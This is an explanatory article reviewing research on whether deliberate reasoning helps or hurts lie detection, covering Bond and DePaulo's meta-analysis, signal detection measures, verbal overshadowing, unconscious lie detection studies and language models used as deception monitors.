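# When explicit step-by-step reasoning makes deception detection worse

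## What would it mean for reasoning to make deception detection worse?

Deception detection is the task of judging, from what someone says or writes, whether they are trying to make someone believe something they themselves think is false. Jurors do it with witnesses, police officers with suspects and shoppers with online reviews. Language models now do it too, sometimes as monitors, which read another model's output and score how likely it is to be deceptive or harmful. People and models can both answer at once or reason in words first. In people, this reasoning is called deliberation, which is conscious, effortful thinking about the evidence before a judgement. In language models, it is called a chain of thought, which is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Developers train some models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought by default.

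Explicit reasoning could make deception detection worse because the reasons that are easiest to put into words may be bad ones. No rule leads from a list of observations to the verdict "lie", whereas in mathematics each written step supports the next. Vrij (2015), in *Deception Detection*, reviews two relevant studies. In an experiment by Kassin and Fong, half of the observers learned the visual signs of lying taught in a widely used American police interview method, such as fidgeting and shifting in the chair. They then did worse on a lie-detection test than the untrained observers. Mann, Vrij and Bull showed police officers videotaped interviews with real murder, rape and arson suspects, and the officers who said they relied most on the same signs were the worst at telling lies from truths. Neither study varied how much the judges reasoned, and the police result is only a correlation. But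 they suggest that reasoning in words gives weight to whatever a judge can articulate, and that much of what people can articulate about liars is wrong.

### Lying, deceiving and being mistaken

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes false to another person, with the intention that this person believe it true. Under this definition, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true. A politician who sincerely but wrongly announces that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied. The prisoner in Sartre's story *The Wall* does lie when he tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, because he believes the comrade is somewhere else, even though the comrade happens to be in the cemetery.

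Deception is a wider category than lying. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him last night. On the traditional definition of lying, Mary has not lied, though she is trying to deceive John. In *Pitfalls and Opportunities in Nonverbal and Verbal Lie Detection*, Vrij, Granhag and Porter (2010) define deception as an attempt, successful or not and made without warning, to give someone a belief that the communicator considers untrue. This definition includes Mary's reply but excludes honest misremembering.

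Fact-checking is therefore a separate task from detecting deception. A fact-checker compares a statement with the world, while a judge of deception has to work out what the speaker believed and intended. The two tasks overlap, since a claim that contradicts the evidence is a good reason to suspect its author. But the judge often has nothing to check the claim against. Someone reading a glowing hotel review, for example, cannot look up whether its writer ever stayed there. Reasoning could make a model better at fact-checking without making it better at detecting deception in such cases.

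Researchers also need to know who lied before they can score anyone's verdicts. In the laboratory, they tell some participants to lie and others to tell the truth, so the experimenter has condoned the lie and participants have little at stake. Field studies have real stakes but need independent proof, such as DNA or reliable eyewitnesses, which is often missing. Vrij describes a field test of the same police interview method that reported 86% accuracy after excluding inconclusive cases. The test had incontrovertible evidence of guilt or innocence in only two of its 60 cases.

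### How well people do without help

The standard human baseline comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled earlier studies from 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 short messages from strangers, usually half of them lies. Judges were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Fewer than one in seven groups of judges averaged above 60%, and the best group averaged 73%.

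Two details matter for any comparison with language models. People told lies from truths about as well from written transcripts as from sound or from video with sound, and better than from silent video, so reading alone is not much of a handicap. Bond and DePaulo also left out studies in which experimenters trained the judges, directed their attention to particular features or gave them systematic aids. The 54% therefore measures unaided judgement in real time, and doesn't show whether careful deliberation would improve or worsen accuracy.

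People are better at recognising truths than lies. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people are reluctant to call a statement a lie because doing so implies that its author is a liar, which is a serious accusation. The communication researcher Timothy Levine offers a different explanation, truth-default theory, in a 2014 paper (reprinted in Targow (2020), *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*, a defence filing in a California murder appeal). Levine argues that people passively presume honesty and often do not consider deceit until something triggers suspicion, such as an evident motive to lie or a clash with known facts. He regards this as adaptive, because most communication is honest and the presumption is usually right. He also thinks that laboratory studies understate the presumption, since asking "lie or truth?" prompts the judge to consider that the statement may be a lie. On his account,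 demeanour is a poor guide, relying on it pushes accuracy down toward chance, and people catch most lies afterwards, through evidence or a confession. Levine now maintains that researchers have tested and replicated all the theory's major claims.

### Discrimination and truth bias

A judge can miss lies for two quite different reasons: an inability to tell them from truths, or a reluctance to call anything a lie. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use for decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. It pictures the judge as forming an impression of how deceptive each message seems and calling it a lie when that impression passes some threshold. Lies seem more deceptive than truths on average, but the two spreads overlap. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, set out the vocabulary for lie detection. Calling a lie a lie is a hit,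 and calling a truth a lie is a false alarm. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d-prime:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d-prime of 0 means no ability to tell lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo's judges averaged 0.24.

When a judge gives graded scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, researchers often report the AUC (the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every threshold). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the scores for lies and truths are normally distributed with equal variance, a d-prime of 0.24 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57.

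Truth bias is a judge's tendency to call messages honest. It is measured as the share of all messages the judge calls truthful when half are lies, so a share above 50% indicates truth bias.

A hypothetical judge flags 60% of lies and 40% of truths when answering immediately, but 40% of lies and 20% of truths after reasoning.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged | 60% | 40% |
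| Truths flagged | 40% | 20% |
| d-prime | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Truth bias | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy when half the texts are lies | 60% | 60% |

Reasoning has made this judge worse for someone who needs to catch liars, because it now detects a third fewer lies. Its accuracy on an even mix of lies and truths is unchanged, since the extra missed lies exactly offset the truths it no longer flags. The change is mostly in the judge's threshold for flagging a statement, though discrimination has also improved slightly. If the original judge had only raised its threshold until it flagged 20% of truths, its hit rate would have fallen to about 37%, compared with 40% for the reasoning judge.

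The difference matters in practice because a shifted threshold is easy to correct. If the reasoning judge gives graded scores, its user can lower the threshold until the judge again flags 40% of truths. On the same assumptions, it will then catch about 63% of lies, slightly more than before it reasoned. Changing the threshold cannot restore lost discrimination. A study that reports only a fall in lies caught has therefore not shown that reasoning makes the judge worse at telling lies from truths.

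When reasoning appears to make deception detection worse, there is some reason to suspect a change in the judge's threshold first. Bond and DePaulo found that groups that caught more lies tended to misjudge more truths (the two accuracy rates correlated at −0.53), and concluded that studies differ mainly in the judges' threshold and much less in their discrimination. Their percent-correct and d-prime figures were almost interchangeable (a correlation of 0.988). *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a preprint that reanalyses 32,776 judgements from fourteen experiments, also finds near-perfect agreement between accuracy measures, but it finds that raw and signal-detection measures of bias diverge. Whether reasoning appears to make a judge more or less trusting may therefore depend on how trust was measured.

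Detecting small changes in d-prime also takes a lot of data. With 100 lies and 100 truths, each d-prime in the example would have a standard error of nearly 0.2, more than twice the gap between 0.51 and 0.59.

### When lies are rare

Which judge looks better depends on the proportion of lies, known as the base rate. Most experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths, unlike most settings outside the laboratory. Suppose the invented judge reads 1,000 texts, of which 10 are lies.

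| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught, out of 10 | 6 | 4 |
| False alarms, out of 990 truths | 396 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 79.6% |

Accuracy now jumps by almost 20 points while the judge catches fewer lies. Nearly all of the gain comes from flagging fewer honest texts. A judge who never flagged anything would score 99%, so overall accuracy is close to useless here. Someone who has to investigate every flag would welcome the change because it halves the workload, but someone guarding against a catastrophe might not. Reasoning adds two missed lies and removes 198 false alarms, so it is worthwhile unless a missed lie is more than 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. If lies and honest texts were equally common, the break-even ratio would be one to one.

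The Park–Levine probability model, part of Levine's theory, calculates expected accuracy as the judge's accuracy on truths times the proportion of truths, plus accuracy on lies times the proportion of lies. Using Bond and DePaulo's averages of 61% for truths and 47% for lies, a judge would score 54% on an even mix, about 60% when one message in ten is a lie, and about 48% when nine in ten are, with no change in ability. The formula assumes that the accuracy rates stay fixed as the mix changes, which may not be true if judges grow suspicious after meeting many lies.

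### Whose reasoning

"Reasoning" can refer to the judge's thinking or the speaker's, which raises two separate questions. The first is whether a judge detects deception better by thinking in words before giving a verdict. The second is whether a monitor detects deception better by reading an AI agent's chain of thought, when it is available, alongside the agent's actions. The chain of thought gives the monitor more evidence, but that evidence may be misleading, so reading it could help or hurt regardless of how much the monitor itself reasons.

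Whether reasoning makes the speaker more honest is a separate question. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that language models facing moral dilemmas recommend the honest option more often when they reason first, whereas earlier experiments had found that people were less honest when they had time to deliberate. A model could become more honest in this way without getting better at noticing when someone else is lying.

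### What different comparisons can prove

The most direct test runs one model on the same texts with and without a chain of thought. The model's training, size and knowledge stay the same, so a reliable difference in its verdicts must come from the reasoning condition. Yuan and colleagues did this for honesty, comparing a model's choice immediately after a dilemma with its choice after deliberating. The content of the reasoning is not the only cause of such a difference, because in their experiments asking a model to reason could tip it toward honesty before it had written any reasoning. The test can also make reasoning look more helpful than it is, since a model trained to think at length may do unusually badly when forced to answer at once.

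Other studies compare a reasoning model with a different model that does not reason. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them deceptive, under three prompts. Their main comparisons paired models from the same company: OpenAI's o3 with GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3. Pairing models by company removes some differences between them but leaves many others. Haiku, for instance, belongs to a smaller and cheaper line of models than Sonnet. This design can therefore show which of two models judges reviews better, but not whether reasoning is the cause. The results also varied, with the reasoning model less trusting than its counterpart in some pairs but not in others.

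Reasoning effort, a setting or token budget that controls how long a model thinks, allows a finer test. The experimenter runs the same texts at different effort levels and looks for a trend. If accuracy falls as the budget grows, the result is inverse scaling, a pattern in which more of some resource makes performance worse. Because the experimenter sets the budget, hard texts cannot be concentrated in the high-effort condition. However, the experimenter can only request a given length. Yuan and colleagues told several models to deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, and a model with only four sentences' worth of things to say may pad the other sixty. A falling trend would then show that forced length hurts accuracy, but not necessarily that the model thinks too much when left alone. Comparing low effort with high effort also does not show whether some reasoning is better than none.

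The weakest evidence comes from sorting a model's answers by length and comparing their accuracy. Models may write more on difficult cases, which produce more errors regardless of answer length. For example, a model might write 200 words on easy texts and get 90% right, but write 2,000 words on hard ones and get 55% right. If it would have scored only 50% on the hard texts with short answers, then longer reasoning helped, even though the raw comparison shows a 35-point drop. Sampling many answers to the same text and comparing the long ones with the short ones removes the differences between texts, but it still cannot show whether the reasoning confused the model or the model kept writing because it was already confused.

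Researchers who study people can also assign deliberation at random, but a participant who has judged a message quickly cannot then judge it again as if for the first time. The researchers therefore have to compare different people or different messages, both of which vary a great deal. Zloteanu and Vuorre point out that some speakers seem dishonest to most judges whether or not they are lying, and that in an experiment with few messages, a handful of these speakers can produce an effect on their own.

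## What is verbal overshadowing, and could it affect the judging of lies?

Verbal overshadowing is the finding that describing something in words, such as a face, can make it harder to recognise later. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) named the effect in *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*, and it is the best-known case of people judging worse after putting an impression into words. Describing a speaker might similarly make people worse at telling whether the speaker is lying.

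### The robbery experiments

In the first of the 1990 experiments, participants watched a video of a simulated bank robbery and then spent 20 minutes on an unrelated filler task. Half then wrote a description of the robber, while the other half listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then saw eight photographs and either picked out the robber or said he was not there. Of the participants who had listed capitals, 63.6% identified him, compared with 38.6% of those who had described him. In the fourth experiment, the description came straight after the video, followed by ten minutes of filler before the line-up. The identification rates were 71.1% without a description and 48.6% with one.

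These experiments were small. The fourth compared 37 people who described the robber with 38 who did not, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about 1 to 44 percentage points. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler also assigned participants to conditions in small groups, so anything odd about one session could have affected several people in the same condition. A 2001 meta-analysis by Meissner and Brigham found an average effect of only about 12 percentage points, and some of the studies in it found no effect or the opposite effect. In 2012 Francis pointed out that this literature had more statistically significant results than such small samples should produce, which suggests that null results had gone unpublished.

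In *Registered Replication Report*, Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) measured the effect in 31 laboratories, using Schooler's original video and line-up. Each laboratory registered its plan before collecting data. Participants watched the 44-second robbery. Half then described the robber for five minutes in as much detail as they could, and half listed countries and capitals. Everyone did a crossword for 20 minutes before the line-up.

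That order was a mistake. The organisers had meant to copy the first 1990 experiment, in which participants did the filler task before writing the description, but they swapped the two in their protocol. A participating lab noticed the error during data collection, and 22 of the labs later reran the experiment in the intended order.

Describing the robber straight after the video lowered correct identifications by 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). Every individual lab's interval included zero, so the effect was detectable only in the pooled results. Describing him just before the line-up lowered correct identifications by 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5), and all 22 labs found a decrease.

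The swap changed two intervals at once. Late describers waited 20 minutes after seeing the robber before describing him, then went straight to the line-up. Early describers described him immediately, then waited 20 minutes for the line-up. Alogna and colleagues therefore could not tell which interval mattered. If the harm arises only when the line-up immediately follows the description, it has little relevance to police work, where the two are usually further apart. If it arises from a gap between the crime and the description, it could affect most witnesses.

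The same uncertainty makes it hard to apply either number to lie detection. Someone who hears a statement, reasons about it and gives a verdict straight away resembles an early describer because there is no delay before the reasoning, and a late describer because there is no delay between the reasoning and the verdict.

### Worse memory or more caution

A witness who fails to identify the robber can pick an innocent person or say that the robber is absent. Among participants who failed to identify him, those who had described him were more likely to say he was absent, whether they described him early or late. The labs' published results also show the breakdown of answers for all participants. In the table, the early-description figures pool the labs' counts, and the late-description figures average the labs' percentages.

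| | Early description | Its control group | Late description | Its control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the robber | 51% | 55% | 38% | 54% |
| Picked someone else | 22% | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| Said "not present" | 27% | 19% | 37% | 21% |

After an early description, right and wrong picks both fell by about four points, as they would if describers had become more reluctant to pick anyone. Among participants who did pick a face, describers were right about as often as controls (69% and 68%). After a late description, right picks fell by 16 points but wrong picks did not fall, so describers who picked a face were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 68% of controls. More caution should have raised that share. Late describers do seem to have been more cautious, since many more of them said "not present", but they also seem to have become worse at telling the robber from the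 other faces.

This reading is tentative because the robber was in every line-up. Alogna and colleagues note that researchers also need line-ups without him to separate memory from caution cleanly. The pattern of errors is also unsettled. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found that the groups made each type of error in almost the same proportions, and *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, which offers a computational model of the effect, describes the typical error as picking a wrong face.

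### Three explanations

Chin and Schooler (2008), in *Why Do Words Hurt?*, divide the explanations into content, process and criterion-shift accounts.

On the content account, the description becomes a second memory that interferes with the first. Words capture faces poorly, so the description is inaccurate, and at the line-up the witness relies partly on "thin face, dark hair" instead of on what the robber looked like. *Attenuating Verbal Overshadowing*, by Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino, points to the sixth of the 1990 experiments, in which giving participants less time to answer reduced the impairment. This suggests that the visual memory survives alongside the verbal one and that people reach it first. In *The Verbal Overshadowing Effect*, Dodson, Johnson and Schooler (1997) found the impairment even when they gave participants a description instead of having them compose one.

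According to the process account, verbal overshadowing comes more from the act of describing than from the words it produces. People recognise a face largely as a whole but have to describe it one feature at a time, and they may still be focusing on separate features when the line-up appears. *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift* (2002) argues that a general shift of this kind explains a variety of findings that interference from an inaccurate description cannot. *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!* reports that the accuracy of a child's description had no correlation with whether the child later identified the face, which fits the process account. But the account also implies that the effect should fade after a delay, as people return to their usual way of looking, and in this study it did not. The children had nothing to do during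 the delay, and a distracting task may be needed to end the shift.

On the criterion-shift account, describing the face makes the witness more reluctant to choose, perhaps because struggling to describe a face lowers confidence, but does not affect memory. This account fits the answers after early description well, but it cannot by itself explain the answers after late description.

### What each account predicts about lies

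Suppose a manager interviews an employee about missing money, writes a paragraph on how the employee came across, and then decides whether the employee was lying. If the content account is right, the written description will compete with the manager's memory of the interview. An inaccurate description should impair the judgment more than an accurate one, and the effect should be small if the manager can replay a recording instead of relying on memory.

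If the process account is right, even an accurate paragraph could impair the manager's judgment, and having a recording would not necessarily help. The manager would weigh the pauses, the eye contact and the details of the story separately, and lose any overall sense of whether the employee was being honest. Doing something unrelated for a while before deciding should reverse the effect. Both accounts predict that the manager would be worse at telling lies from truths, but the process account does so only if the overall impression was more reliable than the separate features.

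The criterion-shift account predicts that how often the manager says "lie" will change while d-prime stays the same, but the direction of the change is less clear. In a line-up, the cautious answer is "not present". If calling someone a liar is the more serious step, as Bond and DePaulo suggest, a cautious judge will call more statements honest, and truth bias will rise. But for a security officer who must not let a threat through, the cautious verdict may be "lie".

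A witness at a line-up compares photographs with a memory of one particular face, whereas someone judging whether a speaker is lying usually has no memory of that speaker lying to compare the statement with. A description may therefore have no comparable memory to overshadow.

Even where overshadowing could occur, it could lower accuracy only slightly. Bond and DePaulo's judges were right about 54% of the time, so losing all ability to tell lies from truths would lower their accuracy by only about four percentage points. Accuracy could fall further only if reasoning led judges to rely on signs that point the wrong way, and that would be a problem with their beliefs about liars rather than overshadowing. An experiment would need roughly 2,400 verdicts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 54% to 50%, even if every verdict were independent of the others, so a small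 study that finds no effect on accuracy is only weak evidence against overshadowing.

### Faces, voices and transcripts

Researchers have reported verbal overshadowing for many kinds of material that are hard to describe. Chin and Schooler list colours, music, voices and abstract figures, and *When do words hurt?* adds maps. According to the latter paper, the demands of the final test can weaken or even reverse the effect. The original work found no impairment for material that is easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement.

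This limit matters for lie detection. A speaker's demeanour and tone of voice are hard to describe, so a judge who watches or listens could in principle be vulnerable to verbal overshadowing. A transcript is already in words, so quoting or paraphrasing it loses much less than describing a face does, and a reader can go back to the original at any time. Much the same is true of a language model judging a transcript, because the text stays in its input while it reasons. Verbal overshadowing is a more plausible concern for models that take images, and researchers have tried a face-recognition test on some of these.

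There is only a weak case that verbal overshadowing affects the judging of transcripts. According to *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise*, the effect is likely when people's perceptual expertise exceeds their verbal expertise, and does not occur when the two are comparable. Someone who has read thousands of hotel reviews might sense that one is fake without having the vocabulary to explain why. If so, having to explain could push them toward worse reasons that are easier to state. Whether readers have such a sense would need to be tested separately, and the 1990 result on spoken statements gives no reason to assume they do.

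Bond and DePaulo's judges did about as well with transcripts as with video, so most of what helps an ordinary judge is probably in the words. Overshadowing is most likely to interfere with how people use demeanour, and demeanour seems to help them less than the words do.

### Judges who explain their verdicts

There is almost no direct evidence of verbal overshadowing in lie detection. A proper test would have some judges describe a speaker, have others do an unrelated writing task, and compare how well the two groups then tell lies from truths. The few experiments that come closest ask judges to give reasons for a verdict.

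The most relevant study is a preprint by Zloteanu and Richardson (2019), *Deception Detection in Pairs*. Participants worked alone or with a partner and either just judged whether a statement was true or a lie, also chose a reason from a list, or explained their decision in their own words. How much they had to explain affected their bias and confidence but not their accuracy. This fits the criterion-shift account better than a loss of discrimination. It is not a strict test, because justifying a decision is not the same as describing a speaker before making one, and because a drop of a few points in accuracy would be easy to miss. Albrechtsen (2007), in *Are Intuitive Responses More Accurate at Detecting Deception than Deliberative Responses?*, also asked one group of judges for reasons, as part of a wider comparison of intuition with deliberation.

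A 2010 dissertation, *Intuition and its component parts in the heuristic processing of deception detection*, offers weaker evidence of the same kind. 238 students judged filmed statements about what the speakers had done on a Friday night, and rated how far each verdict rested on a hunch or on evidence. Verdicts rated as resting more on a hunch were more accurate for true statements, while those rated as resting more on evidence were more accurate for lies. Students who cited more cues were also more likely to say "lie", so the whole pattern could reflect how readily they called a statement a lie rather than how well they could tell lies from truths. Because the students chose how to judge each film, it is also unclear whether looking for cues made them suspicious or the reverse.

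Group discussion also has people put their reasons into words before a verdict, and it seems to improve accuracy. Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport* describes four experiments by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley, in which people watched ten video clips and either judged them individually or discussed them in groups of three first. The groups were slightly more accurate in every experiment and reached as much as 62%, while individuals averaged 54% at best. Majority voting would explain only part of a gap that size, because if three independent judges are each right 54% of the time, their majority is right about 56% of the time. The discussion probably helped, but the benefit may have come from hearing what the other two had noticed, which a judge reasoning alone cannot do.

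## Do people catch more lies by intuition than by deliberation?

Some psychologists think that people are better at detecting lies than the usual 54% accuracy rate suggests, and that conscious thinking gets in the way. They argue that a quick overall impression draws on many faint signs at once, while a judge who deliberates focuses on one or two, often the wrong ones. If so, judges should do better when something keeps them from thinking hard. Several experiments fit this prediction, but a larger replication of one failed, and the other results can plausibly be explained without intuition.

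### Short clips and busy minds

Albrechtsen tried two ways of keeping participants from deliberating, in experiments later published in a 2009 article with Meissner and Susa. In the first experiment, some participants watched a three-minute video statement and others saw only three five-second clips from it. In the second, one group did another task while watching, one group gave reasons for their verdicts, and a control group just watched and judged. Albrechtsen concluded that people detect deception more accurately by intuition than by deliberation.

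Short clips give a judge less to deliberate about, but they also change the evidence. Street and Vadillo (2016) argue in *Can the unconscious boost lie detection accuracy?* that clips draw attention toward demeanour and away from the story. That would make judges more accurate about speakers whose demeanour gives them away, and less accurate about everyone else. Street and Vadillo cite an experiment by Street and Masip in which clips lowered accuracy.

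The second experiment is a better test because all three groups saw the same statements. But an earlier study by Feeley and Young, which Street and Vadillo also cite, found that a second task made judges less accurate. Even if busy judges had an advantage, the experiment would show that giving reasons does harm only if the reason-giving group did worse than the control group, whose members were free to deliberate silently.

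### A distraction before the verdict

In *Unconscious Processes Improve Lie Detection*, Reinhard, Greifeneder and Scharmach (2013) let people watch the videos undisturbed and distracted them afterwards. They drew on the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis's unconscious thought theory, which holds that conscious thought can handle only a few considerations at a time and weighs them badly, while unconscious thought keeps combining all of them when attention is elsewhere. In a typical experiment, people read a dozen facts about each of four cars and then chose one. About 60% picked the best car after a few minutes of distraction, compared with about 25% after a few minutes of thinking about the choice.

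*Can lies be detected unconsciously?* (Moi and Shanks, 2015) describes how Reinhard and colleagues adapted this design. In the first of five experiments, 66 people watched men describe a real or invented internship. One group then spent three minutes on a word puzzle, a second spent three minutes thinking about who had lied, and a third judged straight away. Accuracy was 54.7% overall, and the group distracted by the puzzle did best. Across the experiments, distracted judges outperformed deliberating ones by 0.56 to 0.96 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. In the fifth experiment, the distracted judges' verdicts reflected five cues, four of which help to separate lies from truths. The other groups' verdicts reflected only two cues each, none useful.

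The third group was a poor control because its members knew before watching that some speakers might lie, while the other two groups found out only afterwards. Moi and Shanks point out that without a proper control, nobody can tell whether distraction improved judgement or deliberation impaired it. Only the second would mean that reasoning makes people worse at detecting lies.

Their own two experiments corrected this by not telling any of the three groups about the lying until the videos had ended. The first had 116 participants and the second 110. Everyone watched eight people each describe a holiday for about 100 seconds. Four of the speakers had made theirs up. The participants then judged each speaker from a list of photographs, one group immediately, one after three minutes on a word puzzle and one after three minutes of deliberation.

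| Average d-prime | Immediate | Distracted | Deliberating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.26 |
| Second experiment | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The groups did not differ statistically significantly in either experiment. Moi and Shanks also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about five times as probable if distraction gave no advantage as if it did.

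In the first experiment, participants were right only 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing. Moi and Shanks suspected that their liars had been too convincing, so for the second experiment they recruited new speakers and had them display the cues that Reinhard's distracted judges had apparently relied on. The speakers shifted posture and paused more when lying, and fidgeted more and looked more pleasant when telling the truth. Accuracy rose to 55.8%, close to the level in Reinhard's first experiment, but distraction still did not improve it significantly.

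The first experiment also shows why the number of lies caught can mislead. People who judged immediately called roughly 62% of the videos truthful, while those who deliberated called only about 51% truthful. The averages imply that deliberation raised the share of lies caught from about 36% to 44%, but lowered the share of truths recognised from about 60% to 46%. Deliberators caught more lies because they accused more people, but this shift did not recur in the second experiment, and Moi and Shanks regard it as an anomaly.

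Unlike the original, the replication also took place online and in English, with shorter videos and speakers of both sexes. Any of these changes might matter, although Reinhard and colleagues had found the effect with 30-second videos. There are also doubts about the theory behind the prediction. Moi and Shanks cite one meta-analysis that found a modest benefit of distraction (0.22 standard deviations) across 92 studies of decisions of all kinds. A later meta-analysis, with stricter criteria and a correction for unpublished null results, put the benefit at 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.14.

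### Reactions that judges do not notice

Other researchers have looked for signs that people recognise liars without knowing it. In *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection*, ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney (2014) used videos of suspects denying that they had stolen $100 from a bookshelf. Half of the suspects had taken it. In the first experiment, 72 people watched the videos, according to SowetanLIVE (2014). When asked directly who was lying, they caught 43% of lies and recognised 48% of truths, slightly worse than chance, according to PsyBlog. In the second experiment, 66 people were right 49.6% of the time.

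The participants in the second experiment also sorted words such as "honest" and "deceitful" into the categories "truth" and "lie". Just before each word, a suspect's photograph appeared for 17 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice. They sorted the words slightly faster when the photograph matched the word, as when a liar's face came before "deceitful". Ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney took this as evidence that people tell liars from truth-tellers more accurately unconsciously than when asked to judge who is lying.

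Franz and von Luxburg (2014), in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*, reanalysed the data and showed that this does not follow. Participants were on average 4.4 milliseconds faster when the photograph and word matched. Each participant completed about 180 trials of each type, or nearly 12,000 matching trials in total, so the standard error of the average difference was only 2.0 milliseconds. The observed difference was 2.2 times its standard error, which is statistically significant evidence that the true average difference is not zero (p = 0.03).

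Using the reaction time to classify a single trial as a match or mismatch between photograph and word is harder. Individual reaction times had a standard deviation of 146.5 milliseconds, so the 4.4-millisecond difference was only 0.03 standard deviations (a d-prime of 0.03). With distributions that close together, the best rule is to guess "match" whenever the reaction is faster than the median. This rule is right about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

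With four times as many trials, the standard error would halve to 1.0 millisecond and the same difference would be clearly statistically significant, but the rule would still be right only 50.6% of the time.

When Franz and von Luxburg applied the median rule to the reaction times, it classified 50.6% correctly. Even thresholds chosen with hindsight to suit each participant reached only 53.7%. They also combined trials, since many reactions to the same face might add up to a usable signal. The Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection* reports that the combined reaction times for liars and truth-tellers still overlapped too much for good classification. The journal invited ten Brinke and colleagues to submit a rebuttal, but they declined.

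Levine and Bond, as summarised by Street and Vadillo, separately argued that the indirect measure looked good because participants in these experiments did unusually badly when asked directly. The measure's accuracy was unremarkable compared with direct accuracy in similar studies.

ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) later proposed that people consistently register lies without awareness, and that the information reaches consciousness when missing a lie would cost more than showing distrust. This could explain why people seem so poor at lie detection in everyday settings, where accusing someone is awkward. But it assumes an accurate unconscious signal, which is what the reanalysis failed to find. Even a strong signal of this kind would not show that deliberation does harm, since the experiments did not vary how long or how carefully participants thought before giving a direct verdict.

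Older studies used a simpler indirect method. Judges who didn't know the study was about lying rated, for example, whether a speaker seemed to be thinking hard, and the researchers counted high ratings as "lie" verdicts. These verdicts were sometimes more accurate than direct judgements. Street and Vadillo object that the researchers had chosen a cue they already knew to be useful, so the accuracy may have come from the researchers' knowledge rather than the judges' unconscious. They cite a meta-analysis in which indirect judgements were less accurate than direct ones in roughly 80% of studies. In the successful studies, judges tended to rate informative cues such as cooperativeness, while in the unsuccessful ones they tended to rate uninformative cues such as whether speakers shielded their faces.

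### Squinting at suspects

In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) reasoned that distrust makes people deliberate and trust lets them rely on intuition. They had some participants squint while watching videos, to induce distrust without mentioning it, and had others open their eyes wide, to induce trust. In a pilot study with 24 people, squinting had lowered ratings of how trustworthy people in photographs looked.

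In the first study, 93 students watched eight videos of suspects from the mock-theft experiments and rated how deceptive each suspect was on a seven-point scale. Students who widened their eyes rated liars as more deceptive than truth-tellers (4.22 against 3.27), while those who squinted rated truth-tellers as more deceptive (4.15 against 3.27). In the second study, 54 students each watched one of four silent clips. Squinters again rated truth-tellers as much more deceptive than liars (5.31 against 3.19), while students who widened their eyes or had no eye instructions rated the two about the same.

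Stel and colleagues conclude that deliberation may make it harder to recognise the truth, partly because it leads people to rely on false beliefs about liars. Students in the second study explained what they based their ratings on. When the speaker was truthful, those who squinted mentioned more false signs of lying, such as averted eyes, and this accounted for part of the effect.

This is weak evidence about deliberation. Stel and colleagues did not tell anyone to deliberate, and they did not measure whether squinting made people do so. In the second study, squinters named no more cues in total than the other groups, although people who were thinking harder might have named more. The students also explained their ratings only after making them, so someone who had already decided that a speaker was lying might have looked for signs to justify that decision. The false signs would then be a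 result of the mistake, not its cause.

It is also strange that the squinters in the first study reliably rated liars as more honest than truth-tellers. If false beliefs had only distracted them from useful cues, they should have rated the two groups about equally. They must have responded to something that differed between these particular speakers. The first study had only eight speakers and the second only four clips, so one or two honest people who happened to look shifty could have had a large influence. Each average in the second study came from about nine students, who had each judged a single clip.

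### Where thinking seems to help

Klein and Epley's experiments on group discussion are the best evidence that deliberation can help people catch lies. Groups outperformed individuals mainly because they caught more lies, while they recognised truths about as well. Klein and Epley attribute the improvement to the discussion itself, not to averaging out individual errors or a change in truth bias.

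Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues (2021) report similar evidence in *Structured groups make more accurate veracity judgements than individuals*, from an experiment in which 250 people judged written statements. Putting reasons into words therefore does not always make judgement worse, though these experiments do not show that it helps a person who deliberates alone.

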